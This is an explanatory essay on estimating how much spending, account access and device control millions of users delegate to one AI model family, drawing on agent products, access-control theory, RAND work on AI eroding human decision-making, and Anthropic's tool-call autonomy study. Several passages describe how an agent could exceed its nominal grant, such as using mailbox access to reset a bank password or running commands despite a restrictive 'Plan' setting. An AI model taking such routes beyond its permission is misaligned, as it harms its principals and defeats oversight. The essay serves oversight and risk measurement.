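# Measuring the total real-world authority delegated to one AI model across millions of users

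## Why many small grants to one model might matter

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages or making payments. Meta and OpenAI both began offering such agents to consumers in the autumn of 2026, and each person who sets one up decides what it may access. Measuring the authority delegated to a model means adding up those decisions to estimate how much the model could do in the world on other people's behalf, across a great many separate accounts.

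Suppose a woman lets her AI assistant spend up to $100 a month on groceries and household goods. She has thought about the limit, and losing the money would annoy her but do little harm. If 20 million people set limits that average $100 a month for assistants running on the same model, copies of that model may together spend up to $2 billion a month. Nobody decided to entrust the model with that total, and quite possibly nobody has calculated it.

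The example is invented, but Meta has already faced a similar situation with its Muse agent. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up the agent in the six weeks after its launch on September 8. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase exceeded $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise its credit limits because volumes were higher than expected. Meta seems to have noticed the total volume of purchases when it ran into those limits.

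### Models, agents and principals

The AI model behind an assistant is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. To use the model, a computer takes in text, performs a long series of multiplications with the weights, and produces more text. None of the weights are specific to one user, so a developer such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can serve millions of accounts at once by loading identical copies onto many servers and sending each request to whichever is free. Sessions differ because of the text that arrives with each request: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes or documents that the surrounding software has stored for that user.

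On its own, a model produces only text. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot, which can answer questions and look things up, from an agent, which can handle a whole exchange, such as reading a colleague's email, working out a reply and sending it. A model acts as an agent through tool calls. The software around the model gives it a list of tools and the details each one needs. When the model outputs a request in the right form, such as the name of a checkout tool with an item and a price, the software checks whether the user has allowed that kind of action. If so, it carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Each request is one tool call, the smallest unit of action that developers usually log. Booking a trip may take dozens of tool calls, most of which only read web pages. *How are AI agents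 used?* (Stein, 2026) separates tools for perceiving and reasoning from "action" tools, which change something outside the model by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation that gave it access and on whose behalf it acts. A grant is one principal's permission for one agent to use a stated resource within stated limits, such as the $100 for groceries. A deployer is a firm that builds a product or an internal system on a developer's model, such as a travel site whose booking assistant runs on a rented model. There is often a deployer between the developer and the principal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" in much the same sense, and notes that the European Union's AI Act uses the word for the party the paper calls the user. Developers also build products on their own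 models, as Meta does with Muse and OpenAI does with its agents, called Dots.

At launch in September 2026, each of OpenAI's Dots had its own cloud computer and browser and could connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), but they all ran on the same model, GPT-6 Astra. In November OpenAI began routing different tasks to different models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Terra may now be reading the mail of someone who connected a mailbox in September and never chose Terra. Users grant access to a product, and the developer decides which model uses that access. It therefore makes sense to count delegated authority by model family, meaning models from one developer that share training or weights closely enough to count together.

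### What makes the total interesting

The total of the grants matters to the extent that the copies have a common cause of failure, because it determines how much could be lost on the worst day. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of wasting its whole $100. If 20 million copies fail independently, about 20 fail on an ordinary day, losing $2,000, and more than 50 almost never fail on the same day. Now suppose the copies fail only together, because of a faulty update, and the chance of this is also one in a million per day. Nothing happens for what will probably be many centuries, and then $2 billion is lost in a day. The average daily loss is $2,000 in both cases, but an insurer would need $2 billion in reserve to cover the joint failure and only a few thousand dollars to cover a day of independent failures.

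Stein makes the same argument without the arithmetic. Many agents run on the same underlying models, so a flaw in a widely used model reaches every agent built on it, and a single bad update could set off correlated failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. Real copies surely fall somewhere between the two extremes, but how closely they fail together is an empirical question. Stein also concedes that the structural harms people fear from agents replacing human operators at scale remain mostly theoretical.

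The total is also interesting because no single principal can see it. The woman with the grocery budget sees only her own account. Reed and colleagues find a similar problem in the AI supply chain, where nobody has a complete picture. Developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how people will use them. Deployers adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically able than the developers. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about flaws introduced earlier in the chain. Reed and colleagues are concerned with legal responsibility in regulated industries, but the same problem applies to total spending. If 20 million people each make a sensible decision to let a model spend $100, it can spend $2 billion in total, even though nobody decided on that amount.

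### A number with no holder

A natural objection is that the total is only an artefact of adding up separate grants. The combined horsepower of every car of a given make is also a large number, but no driver can use it all. The copy of the model that buys groceries for one household cannot spend the budget of the household next door, because it has neither the card nor any instruction to use it. Each grant has a limit, and the principal who made it can withdraw it at any time. On this view, nobody holds the $2 billion, so it is a mistake to ask what its holder might do with it.

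Current products lend the reply some support. With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, the user reviews the items, total and card before every purchase and approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a stand-in card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Sellers can refuse agents too. United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform (Constantin, 2026). Dots users are also getting a screen where they can monitor, stop or redirect background tasks (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

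The reply seems right as an objection to picturing the model as one actor with $2 billion to spend. It is a weaker answer to the worry about a common cause, because shared weights make it easier for copies to fail together even if no single actor holds all the authority. Nobody drives every car of one make, but if all those cars have the same faulty brake part, the defect is more serious the more of them are on the road. Revocation is also slower than it sounds, because each principal must first notice that something is wrong, and 20 million people will not notice in the same hour. But shared weights make joint shutdown easier too, at least where the developer hosts the model, because the developer may be able to stop all the copies it runs at once, which nobody could do with 20 million human shoppers.

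The present limits are also not fixed. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or period, as in the grocery grant. An approval step for payments also doesn't cover other actions. Ortiz notes that Dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords. Once signed in to someone's account, an agent can do a good deal without buying anything.

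### From users to grants

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025). Google announced in August 2026 that Gemini had more than a billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*). Google's figure includes people who open the app only once a month, so it can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly figure.

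These figures are only loose counts of people. OpenAI's researchers said in 2025 that they counted signed-in users by login and signed-out visitors by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could count twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* revisits that method and finds no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents. The figure is an even looser guide to authority, because it includes signed-out visitors, who presumably give the model none, since they have no account through which to connect a mailbox or a card.

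A user must take several more steps before making a grant, and people drop out at each. Dots come with ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). ChatGPT has a little over 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve of its weekly users, according to Business Insider figures cited in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). That is at best a rough ceiling on the number of people with a Dot. Fewer still can let an agent pay through ChatGPT's wallet. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) repeats the figure of 1.2 billion, but the company offered the wallet only to Pro subscribers in the United States in November, and added American Plus subscribers in December. Only those who add a card have given their agent a means of paying through it. Many may not want to,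 since most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

The published numbers for Muse measure different things. Zuckerberg's figure of 10 million counts people who had set up an agent by late October. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data from a few weeks after the launch, which showed just over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million using it in some way each week. The smaller figures are better for studying activity, but they may not be better for studying what could go wrong, because an agent that nobody has prompted since September keeps whatever access its principal gave it until she withdraws it.

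The spending figures are incomplete in a similar way. Osmonbekov reports an average purchase of $200 but not the number of purchases, so we can't calculate the total. Muse would be spending $200 million a month if one in ten of the 10 million bought something once a month, and $2 billion if all of them did.

### Capability and market share

Delegated authority is easy to confuse with capability, which is how well a model performs when someone gives it a task and the tools to do it. A newly trained model may outperform every other and hold no grants, while an older, weaker model that runs inside thousands of companies' billing systems has far more authority. Capability and authority can differ because, in Stein's account of agents, the underlying model largely determines how complex a goal an agent can pursue, but its tools determine which actions it can take. ChatGPT can reach a person's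 Google Drive files only if that person enables a tool for it and supplies any credentials the tool needs, so the same model can have wide access in one account and none in another.

Capability still affects authority, because a more capable agent can do more with the same permission, for example by persuading other people to act. Authority, meaning everything an agent can bring about, is therefore wider than permission. Stein adds that a model's tendency to misbehave comes from the model, but whether it leads to harm depends on the tools.

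Market share, the other quantity, is relative. If every developer's customers doubled the limits on their grants, each model would have twice the authority, but no developer's share would change. Market share also doesn't measure what customers let a model do. The developer of the world's most popular homework helper might hold little authority, while a small rival whose model approves invoices for a few hundred large firms might hold a lot. Deployers further widen the gap between market share and authority. CTV News reported OpenAI's statement in 2026 that its models reach more than two million businesses. That figure counts each business as one customer, whether its agent acts for one bookkeeper or a million account holders.

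## Deciding what to count

Counting customers gives a bookkeeper and a bank equal weight, so an estimate of delegated authority has to start from the grants, which vary widely in kind. Suppose by December the woman with the grocery budget has also connected her calendar, her mailbox and the electronic lock on her front door to the same agent, which can also use a web browser. Anyone adding her grants to other people's must first decide how much authority each one carries.

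### Money, permissions and actuators

A total in dollars can easily include the grocery card but not the front door, so it is probably best to count money, permissions and actuators separately. Actuators are the devices, such as locks, vehicles and robots, through which an agent changes the physical world.

The money account records the most that an agent could spend or transfer in a stated period, and its natural unit is dollars per month. The period matters because an agent with a $100 cap that renews each month can spend $1,200 over a year, whereas an agent with full access to a $1,200 savings account can spend it all in a day.

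The permissions account covers what an agent may do in people's digital accounts. A workable unit is one digital account paired with one kind of effect, such as reading a particular mailbox or deleting events from a particular calendar. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, give good reasons to count effects rather than tools, even though tools are easier to count. Permission to use a mail-sending tool doesn't specify which messages go to whom, and a tool's owner can change what it does without changing how it looks to the agent. In their model a grant contains a set of effects, so the estimate counts an effect once even if two tools can produce it, such as deleting an event through either the calendar app or the browser. Dollars must be counted differently because each purchase uses up part of a budget.

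The actuator account lists the number of devices of each type and the movements the agent may command. Ten thousand door locks and ten thousand delivery vans should be listed separately because a van, unlike a lock, can injure someone in the street.

Converting all this into one figure requires putting a price on powers that aren't financial. Suppose copies of model A can spend $2 billion a month and operate 100,000 door locks, while copies of model B can spend $500 million a month and operate a million locks. Model A has more authority if a lock is worth less than about $1,667, and B has more if it is worth more. The data on grants don't establish what a lock is worth. Insurers price ordinary burglaries, which happen one at a time, and it's hard to see how that price could apply to a million doors opening in the same hour.

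Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The theory labels a firm's resources by whether they need protection from disclosure or from tampering, and neither label ranks above the other. To get a number, Parisel weights the two equally so as to favour neither. That is reasonable, but it is a policy choice, and a total built on such weights would change whenever someone revised them. Keeping three accounts instead of a single total avoids this problem, but sometimes leaves two models unranked.

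### What an agent can reach

The next choice is whether to count only what a grant allows directly or everything the agent could bring about by using it. Computer security's standard distinction between permission and authority comes from Mark Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006), a doctoral thesis on how programs can cooperate safely. For Miller, permissions determine what a program may do to the things it can access directly, while authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs it may interact with.

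In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to a password file. Another program, Bob, does not, but it has permission to send Alice messages. If Alice writes whatever Bob's messages specify, Bob has authority to write to the file. A list of Bob's permissions would never show this authority, because it depends on how Alice behaves.

This makes authority much harder to compute than permission. Checking a list of current permissions is trivial, but Miller calls it an unsafe way to judge what a program might do, because it misses indirect routes. Computing a program's eventual authority exactly is intractable, since the answer depends on the behaviour of every program along the way, but one can compute an upper bound. The crudest bound assumes that every program passes on whatever it can, so it never misses a route but includes many that no program would open. A tighter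 bound takes some programs' known behaviour into account. Miller gave these definitions informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), which Miller co-wrote, later proposed formal versions.

The take-grant model is a way to compute a bound of the crude kind. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, published an early version, and Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out its rules. The model draws a system as points joined by arrows. Some points are subjects, such as users, which can act, and others are objects, such as files, which cannot. An arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Two of these rights are special:

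- If x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over something else.
- If x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x itself has.

Two further rules let a subject create new points and remove rights. The question is whether some sequence of these moves can give a particular subject a particular right. In a system made up only of subjects, it can if another subject already has the right and an unbroken path of take and grant arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. The conditions are more complicated when there are also objects, but a computer can still check them in time proportional to the size of the diagram. This was welcome because Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had shown that no algorithm can answer the question for every possible set of rules.

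In the woman's case, the agent, her mailbox and her bank account are three points joined by arrows. The arrow from the agent to the mailbox carries the take right, because whoever can read the mailbox can pick up what arrives there. The arrow from the mailbox to the bank account carries the right to log in, because the bank accepts a link sent to that mailbox as proof of who she is. Most services work in roughly this way. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022) describes the general pattern for a password reset as sending a secret code or link to the registered email address or phone number. Applying the take rule once adds a third arrow, from the agent straight to the bank account, with the right to log in. In practice, an agent with access to her mail could get into her bank account by requesting a reset on the bank's website, following the emailed link and choosing a new password.

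The second arrow exists only if the bank's rules allow it. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) uses a related diagram, the account access graph, which can join requirements with "and" or "or". If the bank requires both the emailed link and a code from her phone, the graph joins them with "and", and an agent that can read only her mail can't get into the account. If the bank accepts either one, the graph joins them with "or", and access to the mailbox is enough. Take-grant has no "and", so the arrow from mailbox to bank belongs in the diagram only where email alone is enough.

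The computation is easy for one household, whose diagram might have a few dozen points. Finding the arrows is the hard part, since nobody has a list of which banks accept what from whom. Snyder's test also assumes that every subject cooperates fully, so it gives the worst case. Testing a real system gives a lower bound, because any route the testers missed could only add to what the system can do. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials, and examined which of them three coding agents could bring about under 13 settings.

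Their results also show that the name of a permission can be misleading. The coding agent OpenCode has a Plan setting that stops its main agent from editing files in the ordinary way. The agent can still run commands that edit files, so it can reach the same 537 outcomes under Plan as under the normal Build setting. In Google's Gemini CLI, the Plan setting also removes the ability to run commands, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

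For a population of millions, it makes sense to report direct permissions as a lower bound and reachable effects as a separate upper bound. The two may be far apart. Checking the bank settings of a sample of users would narrow the gap more than refining the estimation model would.

### Standing, unattended and exercised authority

Standing authority is what an agent could do at a given moment under the grants in force, whether or not it does so. Exercised authority is what it did over a given period. If the woman's agent spent $62 in November, the money account shows $100 a month of standing authority and $62 of exercised authority. The unused $38 may be harmless, or it may be a sign that the grant is larger than the task needs.

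Unattended authority is the part of standing authority that an agent can use without a person approving each action. Suppose a user gives her agent a $100 budget and requires it to check with her before any purchase over $40. The agent can still spend the whole $100 without asking, in purchases of $40, $40 and $20, so its unattended authority is $100. An approval threshold lowers unattended authority only if it applies to the running total of purchases.

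Chen and colleagues found a case in which changing a setting greatly increases an agent's unattended authority but barely changes its standing authority. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks its user for approval, it can produce 597 of the 599 outcomes with the user's help. With the Full Access setting, it can produce all 599, and the share it can produce alone rises from 53% to 100%. In a third setting, another AI model reviews requests in the user's place. Chen and colleagues count this reviewer as a separate participant, but no person approves anything, so all 597 outcomes that Codex can reach in that setting are unattended.

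An estimate of the damage that copies of a model could do in a single hour should use unattended authority, because people cannot block actions that don't require their approval. Exercised authority suits studies of activity and is easier to check because, for example, spending leaves records, but it omits access that idle agents still have.

Any figure for standing authority also needs a date, because grants tend to grow. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues at the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes a suspicious new user who gives an agent very few permissions and considers each further request, then starts clicking OK without much thought, and finally grants broad access to stop the interruptions. Developers can also change the figures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, says that Claude Code, the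 company's coding agent, asked users by default before running commands or modifying files. In August the company made auto mode, which lets the agent work for longer without stopping, the default on several of its plans. A change like that can raise unattended authority across many accounts without any principal making a new grant.

### Refunds, caps and approvals

It seems wrong to count a grant of authority at full value if its effects are easy to undo, a cap limits it, or a person can block its use. One could discount such grants, but the three cases call for different treatment.

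A spending cap is the simplest limit to count, because it sets the size of the grant. If the agent can spend $100 a month from an account that holds $4,000, the entry is $100. This holds only if software or the card network enforces the cap; the agent's instructions and its assigned task don't count as caps. Bucci and colleagues give the example of an agent allowed to move money so that it can pay bills on time, which could use the same access to put the money into a risky venture. Wei and Xiong observe that two agents allowed one purchase each will make two, so the cap has to belong to the card, and every agent using it has to draw on the same remaining sum. Even then, two copies that check the balance at the same instant may both spend the last $100, unless the software reserves the money before it approves either purchase.

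Reversibility is a matter of degree. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists it among the features of a task that should govern how freely people delegate the task. The paper contrasts irreversible acts, such as executing a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, with reversible ones, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry. Disclosure is especially hard to reverse, since withdrawing an agent's access to a file does not take back what it has already passed on. It is better to record how an effect can be undone than to multiply the entry by some fraction, because a refund reduces the eventual loss but not what the agent can do. Refunds also may not work at scale. A shop can take back one unwanted order, but probably not those of several million households in the same week.

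Human approval looks like the strongest reason for a discount, but the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. If users refused requests at random, their approval would justify a 3% discount, turning $100 into $97. But the 97% doesn't show how many bad requests they catch. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If two requests in a hundred are bad, users who refuse three could be catching both bad ones, or catching neither and refusing three good ones. Anthropic published the figure to argue for replacing manual review, and it may well be right, but setting a discount would require mixing known bad requests in with good ones and counting how many of the bad ones users refuse. Until someone does that, it's safer to report unattended authority beside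 the standing total and leave the rest undiscounted.

### Which copies count as one model

The authority that different households grant should be added together only if the same model exercises it. Counting by individual agent would be of little use, because agents may last only seconds. Bucci and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to the identification number of a car that has just hit yours. You might want it, but whoever started a harmful agent can start another that behaves the same way, so it matters more who gave the instructions or who provided the model. However, "the model" can mean several things.

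| Boundary | What it groups | Purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Exact copies of one file | Tracing a defect to the file that contains it |
| Same version | Everything a developer serves under one release name | Withdrawing or replacing a faulty release |
| Same family | One developer's models that share training or weights closely | Estimating the largest joint failure |
| Family and derivatives | Also models that others have fine-tuned from it | Tracing flaws that derivatives inherit |
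| Product | Every model that the product may use | Telling users what they have delegated |

The two narrowest boundaries can differ, because a developer may serve a compressed copy of a model under the original's name, or replace the weights without changing the name. Both are too narrow for estimating how much could go wrong at once. A new version usually inherits much of its predecessor's training, and can inherit its weaknesses too. If grants move from an old version to a new one over several months, a count by version would show two medium-sized totals instead of one large one, so the model family is the better default. How closely related the members of a family must be depends on whether they fail together, and the boundary should change if tests show that they don't.

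Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, slightly changes a model's weights to suit a particular purpose. A hospital's fine-tuned model may keep a flaw from the original, so it belongs in the family total when the question is about shared flaws. But if the hospital runs the model on its own machines, it should also be listed separately, because the developer cannot switch it off or repair it there. A total of what the developer could halt in an emergency should leave it out.

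Products that switch between models, such as OpenAI's Dots, make the standing totals for single models overlap. If such a product may send any shopping task to either of two models, each has standing authority over the whole $100, because either could spend it. The total for the two together is still $100, so adding their separate totals would count the same budget twice. Exercised authority can be divided between the models, because only one makes each purchase, provided that the developer's log shows which one.

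### One user's record

Wei and Xiong propose a grant format that works well as the basis of a record. Each grant lists its issuer, the agent that received it, the task, the permitted effects and any limits on them, the conditions that must hold before the agent acts (such as a review), its duration, and a version number. They have not measured the scheme in use. A record for counting also needs some additional fields.

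The table below gives the woman's record for December 1, 2026, which is invented. She is the principal on every line, and the agent is a shopping and household assistant that switches between two models of one family. The grants last until she withdraws them.

| Field | Credit card | Calendar | Email | Front-door lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Buy groceries and household goods | Arrange appointments | Sort and answer mail | Let in deliveries, lock up at night |
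| Account | Money | Permissions | Permissions | Actuators |
| Permitted effects | Spend | Read, change, delete | Read, send, delete | Lock, unlock |
| Limit | $100 a month | None | None | One door |
| Approval | Purchases over $40 | None | Sending and deleting | Unlocking |
| Standing | $100 a month | 3 permissions | 3 permissions | 1 lock |
| Unattended | $100 a month | 3 permissions | 1 permission | Locking only |
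| Exercised in November | $62 | Read, changed | Read, sent | Locked 22 times, unlocked 3 |
| Also reachable | Nothing | When the house is empty | Bank account with $4,000 | Entry to the house |
| Undoing it | Returns, except food | Edits and most deletions | Deletions, but not sent mail | Relocking, but not a break-in |

Her direct totals are $100 a month, six permissions and one lock. The model can spend the $100, use four of the permissions and lock the door unattended. If her bank resets passwords by email alone, she could lose $4,100 in the first month, made up of $100 on her credit card and $4,000 from her separate bank account. With a debit card on the same account, the total would be $4,000, because the $100 would come out of the same balance.

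The email column is the most worrying because a password reset only requires the agent to read her mail, so approving every message it sends doesn't prevent one. The agent could therefore get to the $4,000 without her involvement unless the bank has its own checks. The lock is better protected because unlocking it needs her approval. If she dropped that condition, the calendar would make the lock more dangerous, since the agent could learn when nobody is home and then open the door. Parisel's theory concerns combinations like this, in which each permission looks harmless when reviewed separately.

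A developer could easily fill in some of these fields across millions of accounts, but others would be nearly impossible to fill in. The cap and the list of connected apps are probably in its database. It has no record of the bank's reset policy or of when the woman last thought about what she had delegated.

### Influence without a grant

Even a complete record like this can leave out much of what a model does in the world. Software that an agent wrote last year keeps running after the agent's access has ended. The largest omission is advice. If a model recommends the same investment fund to five million savers and most of them buy it, the model has moved a great deal of money without being granted any authority over it.

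In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, another draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu treat advice as influence on decisions and say that a system exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes something. This distinction simplifies record-keeping, because advice has no cap, expiry date or list of permitted effects. But under Miller's definition, Bob has authority over a file if Alice writes to it whatever he asks her to, and a model is in the same position as Bob when a saver buys whatever it recommends. There is therefore a case for calling some advice authority, but measuring it would require knowing how often people follow it.

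*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, treats influence as a matter of who decides. It builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AI systems they contain.

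A committee of five that votes by majority illustrates what these numbers measure. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten. If AI systems replace two of the members, one coalition is all human and nine are mixed, so the humans can still decide alone if all three agree. If an AI system replaces a third member, no all-human coalition remains, and the three AI systems can decide by themselves. These replacements change the composition of the coalitions but not their size. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea of a minimal coalition to software, to distinguish outcomes that Codex can bring about alone from those that also need the user.

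Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which humans could lose control of decisions. Organisations may remove people from decision-making roles, or they may include AI systems in the group that decides. The third way, agenda control, is the closest to advice. If an AI system cuts forty possible suppliers to a shortlist of three and five humans then vote, the humans make the final choice without having considered the other thirty-seven. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people don't know about the options they never see. In the terminal state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

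This measure and the three accounts can rank the same delegations in opposite orders. Twenty million grocery budgets make a very large entry in the money account, but people who hand over the choice of detergent lose little say in anything that matters to them. An AI system that draws up the shortlists for a country's senior judges might have no money, permissions or actuators, but still have a good deal of influence over how the country is run. The RAND approach is also harder to apply across a whole population, because someone has to identify each decision and work out who is decisive in it, whereas a spending cap is already a number in a database. Boudreaux suggests simpler trends to watch: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. RAND is now developing what it calls agency audits, which would assess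 how a new model affects human decision-making where people use it.

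## Counting from inside: what the developer's records show

The developer is the obvious source of records like the woman's, because a model does nothing for her until someone sends it a request. The developer can reconstruct more or less of her delegation from those requests, depending on who built her assistant and where they run the model.

### From the developer's own app to a downloaded file

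If she uses an app that the developer built, the developer has most of what it needs and can tie each tool call to a session. But *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a monitoring tool of the same name, points out that an agent's log of its own actions doesn't show the actions of programs the agent starts. The log might record that the agent ran a script to tidy the inbox, but not that the script deleted 4,000 messages. To capture such actions, the tool records every program's network traffic and requests to the operating system. That would be hard to do on millions of customers' own laptops.

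Now suppose a supermarket built her assistant on the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send text to the model and get text back. Each request contains the supermarket's instructions, the available tools and the conversation so far, so the developer can see the model generate a $62 order, which the supermarket's software then places. The developer learns the result only if a later request includes it, and it may never learn of the $100 cap, which the supermarket could enforce in its own database.

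The developer may not keep the text either. Anthropic doesn't store API customers' prompts and outputs by default, according to its *API and data retention*, but it requires at least 30 days' storage for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that this is because some kinds of misuse can be detected only across many requests.

The supermarket could also rent the same model from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), in which case the developer may see none of the text. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for Fable 5.2 and its two predecessors for up to 30 days, carries out any human review itself, and doesn't share them with Anthropic. For most of the OpenAI models it resells, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automated classifier flags and doesn't share it with OpenAI, according to *Amazon Bedrock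 abuse detection*.

These limits come more from contracts than from technology. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS customers could use it only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS has since ended that sharing. Google Cloud sells one form of Claude in which Anthropic processes the data and another in which Google does. Anthropic could therefore have very different records for two supermarkets that use the same model on the same cloud.

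If the supermarket downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers, the developer gets no usage records. The developer may know how many times people have downloaded the file, but one download could serve a hobbyist or a bank with ten million customers.

The gaps are probably largest where agents have the most authority. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes a scheme that lets firms keep monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems search the data for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the firm's own staff. Anthropic designed the scheme with more than 100 customers and discussed it with every American bank that counts as systemically important worldwide. OpenAI is testing a system with a similar aim, which would send it a narrow safety signal without retaining customers'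 data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The customers whose agents could move the most money are therefore among the most likely to keep their records to themselves, so an estimate based on the other customers could be far too low even if it covered most of the traffic.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the published study that comes closest to measuring authority. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, which thousands of customers use, but it could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same session. It therefore also studied whole sessions of Claude Code, which show how people supervise an agent from start to finish, though only in one product used overwhelmingly for software. Anthropic's own model, Claude, read the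 instructions and conversation accompanying each API call and judged what kind of work was under way, what safeguards applied, whether a human took part, and whether the action was reversible.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Claude also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Most calls scored low on risk, but the exceptions included moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory and retrieving patients' medical records.

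People supervised harder tasks less closely. They took part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

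Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between an agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may suit coding, where a user can usually undo a bad edit, but the agent can still use its authority unattended, such as by sending an email or paying a bill before anyone interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The share of sessions that run without manual approval has presumably risen since auto mode became the default on several plans.

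### Why a share is not a total

Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of tool calls, so readers can't convert its percentages into totals. If Claude made a billion tool calls in one year, 0.8% of them would be 8 million irreversible actions. If it made ten billion the next year and the share halved to 0.4%, the number of irreversible actions would still rise to 40 million.

The sample has almost a million calls, so chance variation in the 0.8% is less than 0.02 percentage points either way. Misclassification could matter far more, because irreversible actions are so rare. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible action in 200 as irreversible, those mistakes would make up about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points, and the true total for a billion calls would be about 3 million irreversible actions. If it made no such mistakes but missed half of the irreversible actions, the total would be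 16 million. These error rates are invented, but someone would have to measure the real ones before using the 0.8% in an estimate.

Sampling by call also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose a coding job takes 300 calls and a shopping job takes ten, the last of which is a payment. A thousand of each would produce 310,000 calls. Only about 0.3% of those calls would be payments, even though half of the jobs ended in one.

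Even a perfect count of irreversible actions would not show how much money was involved, because the study reports no amounts or spending limits. One group of calls came from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 and a risk score of 2.2. Readers can't tell from these scores whether the accounts held $50 or $5 million. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades took place, since a developer testing an agent with play money may send the same requests as a real trader. It believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests.

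The lack of sessions is another problem, because 8 million irreversible actions could mean that 8 million people's agents each sent one email, or that a few agents sent millions. The analysis would also miss a dangerous combination, such as checking the woman's calendar and then opening her front door, if the two calls arrived as separate requests.

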